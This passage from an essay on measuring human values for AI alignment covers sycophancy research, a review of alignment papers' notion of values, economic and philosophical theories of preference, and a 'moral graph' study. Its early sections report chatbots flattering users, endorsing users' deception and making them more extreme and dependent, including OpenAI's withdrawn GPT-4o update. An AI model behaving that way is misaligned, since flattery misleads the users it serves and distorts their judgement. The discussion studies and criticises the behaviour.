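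These statements averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as top-of-mind rather than deeply reflective. Two people who independently classified a tenth of the statements agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but the variety in what people asked for would be hard to dismiss.

### When people like being flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

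Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings. But the episode shows that users can like a change at first and the company can still come to see it as a mistake within a week.

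Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the replies more, rated them higher in quality and were more willing to ask the chatbot for advice again.

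Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with more than 3,000 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased.

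These results make the raters' problem harder than the short story example suggests. Those raters could have known that the frank reply was better and chosen the praise anyway. If so, a developer could get a more useful answer by asking which reply was more accurate rather than which one they liked. But Cheng's participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality, so the flattery had apparently influenced their judgement as well as their liking. Watson noted that a desire can colour a person's evaluations in this way. A man who has just heard that he was right to shout at his sister may sincerely call the advice excellent. He might think differently a month later, after hearing his sister's side, but nobody would normally ask him again.

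The experiments don't show that people always prefer flattery. Someone checking a tax form presumably wants the right number more than praise. Participants also had no particular reason to find out whether the advice was good, whereas a user outside the experiments might learn it was bad by losing a friend. But she might also keep asking the chatbot because its answers would still support her.

Researchers have begun to use the Facebook experiment's method to study chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) offered people an $80 bonus for following an instruction to stop using AI, and its title gives the main result. The researchers recruited 625 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than three times the effect that leaving Facebook had on well-being, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect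 as small as Facebook's.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend or according to human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers in this field take values to be. They started from four influential papers on training language models and other AI systems with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. At least two team members read each of these papers and answered a list of questions about it.

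They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. Ninety per cent treated values as measurable, and 91 per cent did not say which group's values a system should follow. Among the papers that used human raters, 77 per cent did not say how many.

A paper that uses preferences in place of values assumes that raters choose the reply they judge best. This assumption may be harmless when raters pick the clearer of two summaries. But for advice about a quarrel, it ignores the difference between what raters choose and what they judge best, which Cheng's experiments were designed to investigate.

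The percentages are less exact than they look, because the people reading the papers often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent. They also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Question about the paper | Agreement | Kappa |
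|---|---|---|
| Are values preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Are values individual or collective? | 60.8% | 0.03 |

Two readers can agree on 75 per cent of papers largely by chance when most answers are the same. If each answered "no" for a random 80 per cent of the papers, they would be expected to agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreeing on 75 per cent would then give a kappa of (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.22. The claim that most papers substitute preferences for values is therefore better supported than the exact share of papers that fail to define values. The answers about static or collective values are too unreliable to support much.

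The starting papers also made a high figure for preferences likely. All four dealt with training AI systems on human feedback, so many of the papers that cite them would naturally use comparisons between replies. A review that started from moral philosophy or work on AI and law would probably have found more about principles. The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether newer proposals for asking people about their values directly have changed what alignment researchers measure.

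## Ways of measuring values, and their limits

Researchers have taken four main approaches to measuring what people value, and not only what they choose. The table describes how each would apply to a single respondent.

| Approach | What the researcher tries to find out | What this assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct her choices | What she would choose if she made no errors | Errors differ from tastes, and removing them leaves one answer | Nobody can observe the corrected choice |
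| Use only choices that agree | Which options she never takes when a given alternative is available | Her choices deserve respect unless they conflict | Some options stay unranked, and steady bad habits count as good for her |
| Help her form a judgement | What her objectives are and how she would trade them off | Guided thought improves her answer | The answer depends partly on the method |
| Ask for her standards | What she pays attention to in choices that matter to her | She can describe her standards and recognise better ones | The interviewer can supply the answer |

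### Correcting the choices

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi wanted social policy to count only true preferences, and he also excluded antisocial ones, such as those based on envy or sadism.

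The definition works well for the engineer whom a recruiter misled about a consultancy's hours. She would prefer the council job if she knew the real hours, so that is her true preference. But suppose she knows the hours and gives pay more weight whenever the salary figures are in front of her. To apply the definition, we would have to decide whether looking at the figures puts her in a better or worse state of mind for choosing.

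Philosophers have developed similar "full-information" accounts. Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. A smoker could test her craving by picturing damaged lungs whenever she wanted a cigarette. But some cravings would probably survive this, even in smokers who reject them. The test would probably also eliminate some good desires. For example, a man who vividly pictured his friends digesting their food might lose all desire to have dinner with them.

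In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton made the fully informed person an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, so his informed counterpart would want him to want clear fluids. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Michael Smith applied the idea of an adviser to Watson's squash player. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player might hit his opponent if he got that close, so a rational adviser would want him to leave the court.

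David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single adviser could know what all of a person's options are like. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know each from the inside. But part of living as an Amish farmer may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and an adviser who has also lived as a film star can't have that experience. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all at once, and we have no particular reason to trust her reaction. She might even conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, just as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

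Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information could also change the adviser's character. The engineer could reasonably ask why she should listen to someone who has lived a thousand lives and no longer cares about her children's bedtimes.

Brandt, Railton and Smith were explaining what is good or reasonable for a person, not how to measure it, and a researcher can't interview a fully informed adviser. Economists have nevertheless used the same idea for practical purposes. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a decision bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They took the term "preference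 purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, though they later acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse it.

They object that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Economists attribute inconsistent choices to the shell and try to work out what the agent inside would have chosen. But they assume that this inner agent is rational without describing its psychology. If people form preferences by noticing some things and overlooking others, then removing those influences may leave no preference.

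Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked whether they would sell it. Students who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon rather than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. More information would hardly help them, since they already know what the snacks taste like and when they get hungry.

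Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price regardless of how anyone perceives them. No similar ranking exists for a mug and $5, or for an apple and a Mars bar.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On a structural account, an economist can ask which preferences would make a student's attitudes coherent without claiming that some part of her already has those preferences. This reasonably answers the psychological objection. But the student could coherently value the mug at $3.12 every time or at $7.12 every time, so coherence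 determines the price only if her other attitudes favour one figure.

### Using only choices that do not conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare by what people choose, without inferring what they are really after. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. This definition avoids having to decide which of her conflicting choices is the mistake.

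They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect what she chooses but that a planner does not treat as relevant in evaluating the result. Examples are the wording of the question, the default option and the time of the decision. C(X, d) is the set of options she would be willing to choose. The criterion is then

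x P* y if, whenever X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

Suppose one student had both of the median prices for the mug. The table shows what she would do with three offers of cash.

| Cash | If she can choose the mug or the cash | If she already owns the mug | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug |
| $5 | Takes the cash | Keeps the mug | Not ranked |
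| $8 | Takes the cash | Sells the mug | Cash |

She never takes $2 when she could have the mug, so the mug is better for her than $2. By the same reasoning, $8 is better for her than the mug. Her choices between the mug and $5 conflict, so the criterion doesn't rank those two options. An economist who needed to value the mug could say only that it was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

The remaining rankings can never form a circle. If an apple beat a Mars bar, the Mars bar beat a rice cake, and the rice cake beat the apple, then the person couldn't choose any of them when offered all three, because the option that beat it would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she is willing to choose something from every finite set of options, so the circle is impossible.

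They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Never overruling choices is an advantage if people's choices are a good guide to their welfare. If the smoker buys cigarettes every time she could buy patches, then cigarettes are better for her by this criterion, whatever she thinks about quitting. Norma always splits the money equally but secretly wishes that someone would give her all of it, and the criterion would rank an equal split as better for her than keeping everything.

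Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to disregard some choices, such as those in which someone has confused or manipulated the chooser. If we disregarded the late-afternoon choices of snack, we might rank the apple above the Mars bar. We could argue for this by saying that a hungry person lacks self-control, but somebody else could argue that people who have just had lunch fail to appreciate how good a Mars bar is. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute about choices made at different times, and conclude that choices alone can't settle it. They would keep both sets of choices and accept that the options are unranked.

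The criterion also requires separating ancillary conditions from the options themselves. If every detail of a situation counted as part of the option, each option would appear in only one situation, and a planner would learn nothing useful from the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the decision instead. A red car would still be red, so colour is part of the option, but the buyer would no longer have chosen it herself, so who chose it is an ancillary condition. This is sensible for cars, but Norma cares most about whether she chose the division herself, and the test would not count that as part of the option.

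### Helping people form a judgement

If people construct their preferences while answering a question, an interviewer might help them do it well. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney advised people to work out their objectives before looking at the options. The analyst keeps asking why an objective matters until the person says it matters for its own sake. A shopper may want nets over ponds of waste oil because uncovered ponds kill birds. If she has no further reason for wanting to save the birds, saving them is a fundamental objective and the nets are a means to it. She might be equally happy with a cheaper way of keeping birds off the ponds.

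Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic recommended an approach of this kind for environmental surveys in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993). They thought an interviewer should act more like an architect helping people construct a value than an archaeologist uncovering a buried price. Participants would divide the decision into parts, judge how much each part mattered and combine the judgements, instead of naming one figure for a whole policy.

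A weighted total lets a participant see where the answer came from. If the engineer is unhappy with the job her total favours, she can check whether a weight is wrong or a goal is missing. A shopper who says she would pay $25 to save some birds has no list of weights and goals to check.

But the weights can depend on the procedure. Suppose the shopper says that saving 2,000 birds a year matters as much to her as $25. If each bird counts equally, she values a bird at 1.25 cents, and saving 20,000 birds should matter as much to her as $250. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes like this. If the shopper still said that the 20,000 birds mattered as much as $25, her value for each bird would fall to an eighth of a cent. She would then have much the same problem as the shoppers who offered about the same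 amount however many birds they were saving.

Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that an objective gets more total weight if the analyst splits it into parts. Harm to wildlife would therefore tend to count for more if a questionnaire listed ducks, geese and wading birds separately.

People also find it hard to list their own objectives. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney asked participants to list what mattered to them in a decision, then showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The longer list may have reminded them of things they already cared about, or persuaded some of them to care about new ones.

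*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested how stable people's answers are without an analyst's help. It asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–20% of the time. Most answers therefore stayed the same, but a single survey would have misreported some people's usual view.

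An analyst could probably get steadier answers, if only because people would remember what they had worked out. A harder test would be to have the same person work with two analysts who started from different lists of objectives. If her weights were similar both times, that would be evidence that they reflected her values and not the lists.

### Asking for the standard behind a choice

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's standards directly. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, if she regards paying attention to them as part of living well. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend. You check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects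 a value, because you care about intimacy for its own sake.

Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. When a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had acted on a similar value, or whom they admired for living by it. It summarised each participant's answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

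This sometimes made opposing views look more compatible, because one reply could satisfy both sides. For example, someone who would usually say "pro-choice" might want the chatbot to help the girl make her own decision without imposing an agenda, while someone who would tell her to follow her religious leader might want it to help her find people with more life experience.

The researchers then found out which values participants considered wiser. A new value counted as wiser than an old one if a person who learned to choose by the new value would no longer need the old one, because the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value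 to the new one for that context. They called the resulting network a moral graph.

The study used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. If one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, then D also gets some credit from the first participant's vote. This assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B.

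The sample was 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a values card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small circle. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. Each participant also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought theirs was fairly placed.

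These results are encouraging, especially for a question about abortion, but they mostly show that participants liked the process. Participants had seen only a small part of the graph when they called their position fair, and with only 100 arrows, most pairs of the 85 values have no direct comparison. The study also didn't test whether a participant would produce the same card again or whether the cards predicted what people did.

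Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether the values of people with relevant experience would rise to the top of the ranking. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. It appeared in only 22 per cent of the 60 conversations, or about 13, and one value from one scenario is weak evidence that the method finds expertise.

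*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument for studying the standards behind preferences. It describes a decision in three stages. The engineer first evaluates each job by each of her goals, then weighs the goals against one another, if she can, and finally chooses. Her preference for the council job over the consultancy appears only at the second stage. From that preference alone, we couldn't tell whether she would like a third job, at a university, but we could make a good guess if we knew her goals and how she weighed them.

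In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, preferences are evidence about values. People who compare a chatbot's replies are usually asked something like which reply follows the instructions better. Their answers help developers estimate a standard, such as helpfulness, but are weak evidence of what the raters want in their own lives. The researchers therefore think that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, and that society should agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who respects a person's values and doesn't claim to know which option is best when the choice is hard.

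Treating preferences as evidence doesn't remove the problem of flattery, because a rater who prefers praise for her short story may give misleading evidence about what is helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a decision made after long thought is better evidence than a hasty one. This would help to rule out the interpretation that a smoker always does what she hates. But it explains forgetting or rushing better than craving, since the smoker has had years to think about cigarettes.

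Several of the same researchers developed these ideas further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They argue that institutions, as well as AI systems, need "thick models of value", which record why people value things and how their values are related. A platform with such a model would be less likely to treat compulsive scrolling as a wish to connect with friends. They also criticise giving AI systems principles in ordinary language, since an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

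### Calling a choice a mistake

Edelman and colleagues point out that a theory of preferences can't determine what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary. Economists have to bring in that judgement from outside the theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads to a similar conclusion about inferring goals from behaviour.

The same is true of asking people for their standards. Edelman and colleagues suggest leaving out criteria that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. But a man might sincerely want wealth for its own sake. The interviewer must then either accept his answer or assume he hasn't understood himself. A decision analyst faces the same choice when she asks him why he wants the money and he says he just does.

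Judging choices against a standard doesn't make the results arbitrary. Nearly everyone would agree that paying extra for identical electricity is a mistake. When the standard is more controversial, researchers can state it and check whether their conclusions change under a different one. For example, an economist could report how people rank the snacks both with and without the late-afternoon choices.

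### Values without a common scale

A person may be unable to rank two options even when she understands both perfectly. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case to explain incommensurability, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

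The usual test of whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. Let A be joining the Free French, B be staying at home, and A+ be joining with a slightly better chance of being useful. The student prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equally good, he would also have to prefer A+ to B. If he still can't decide between A+ and B, then A and B were not equally good.

No single score can represent such a case. If A and B had the same score, A+ would have a higher score than both. If their scores differed, one would be better than the other. This is a problem for any method that produces a weighted total, including decision analysis and the reward functions developers use to train chatbots.

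Listing the options that involve a trade-off between objectives doesn't identify hard choices. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better than the other in some respect, so both would be on the list, but the choice between them isn't hard. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't identify hard choices either. It would leave A and B unranked if the student chose differently on different days, but he might do that because he was tired.

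Some philosophers, a minority according to Wang, think that one option in a hard choice is better but that we can't tell which. Whether they are right may not matter for measurement, because experiments cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people sometimes can't rank their options. A survey that forces the student to choose will record a preference he doesn't have, so it should let him say he can't decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a single score is often adequate for everyday tasks such as buying groceries, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

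### Values that change with experience

A person's choices can change the values a researcher is trying to measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art form to appreciate it better. A man who finds opera dull might take singing lessons and come to love it. If we asked him about opera before and after the lessons, he would give different but sincere answers. The second answer is better informed, so a full-information account would probably favour it.

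Preferences can also change without people becoming better informed. According to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A woman whose family has never let her study may stop wanting to, and what she later says she wants would reflect her family's restrictions more than the value of education to her. The lower price that people put on Facebook after four weeks away may reflect better information, adaptation or both. An AI system that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences may also change them.

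Each arrow in the moral graph represents such a change, from one value to a wiser one. But participants were judging fictional people, so the study couldn't show whether anyone who had actually made the change would be glad of it. Researchers could follow people for several years and ask them, but someone whose values had changed for the worse might still approve of the change.

### Answers that come from the interviewer

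GPT-4 conducted the interviews for the moral graph, drafted the cards and wrote the stories. The researchers had it make each change of values in the stories look like a gain in wisdom. A participant who agreed that a character had become wiser may therefore have been judging the writing as much as the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say researchers still need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to test this would be to show half the participants a story in which the character's values change in the opposite direction.

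Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what a person would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. They were criticising methods that treat any text as a statement of values, but the warning applies to values cards too. Participants said they finished with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. A good interview would have that effect, but a well-written card that wasn't quite what they meant might have it too.

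Language models can also distort answers when they sort them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale initially let a model create its own categories for people's statements about AI. The categories were useful at first, but as the model read more statements, they became too broad or repeated one another. The model rarely corrected them, so the researchers had a person classify the statements. A study that merges hundreds of people's values could lose real differences in the same way, particularly when people use one word for different things.

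Human interviewers can also change people's answers, as the experimenter did in the early betting experiments. Challenging an answer can keep an interviewer from recording a slogan, but it may also lead the participant to repeat her opinion instead of giving his own. A second interviewer who hasn't seen the first card could help by talking to the same participant a month later. If the second card resembled the first and fitted what the participant had done in the meantime, the standard on it would be more likely to be his own.
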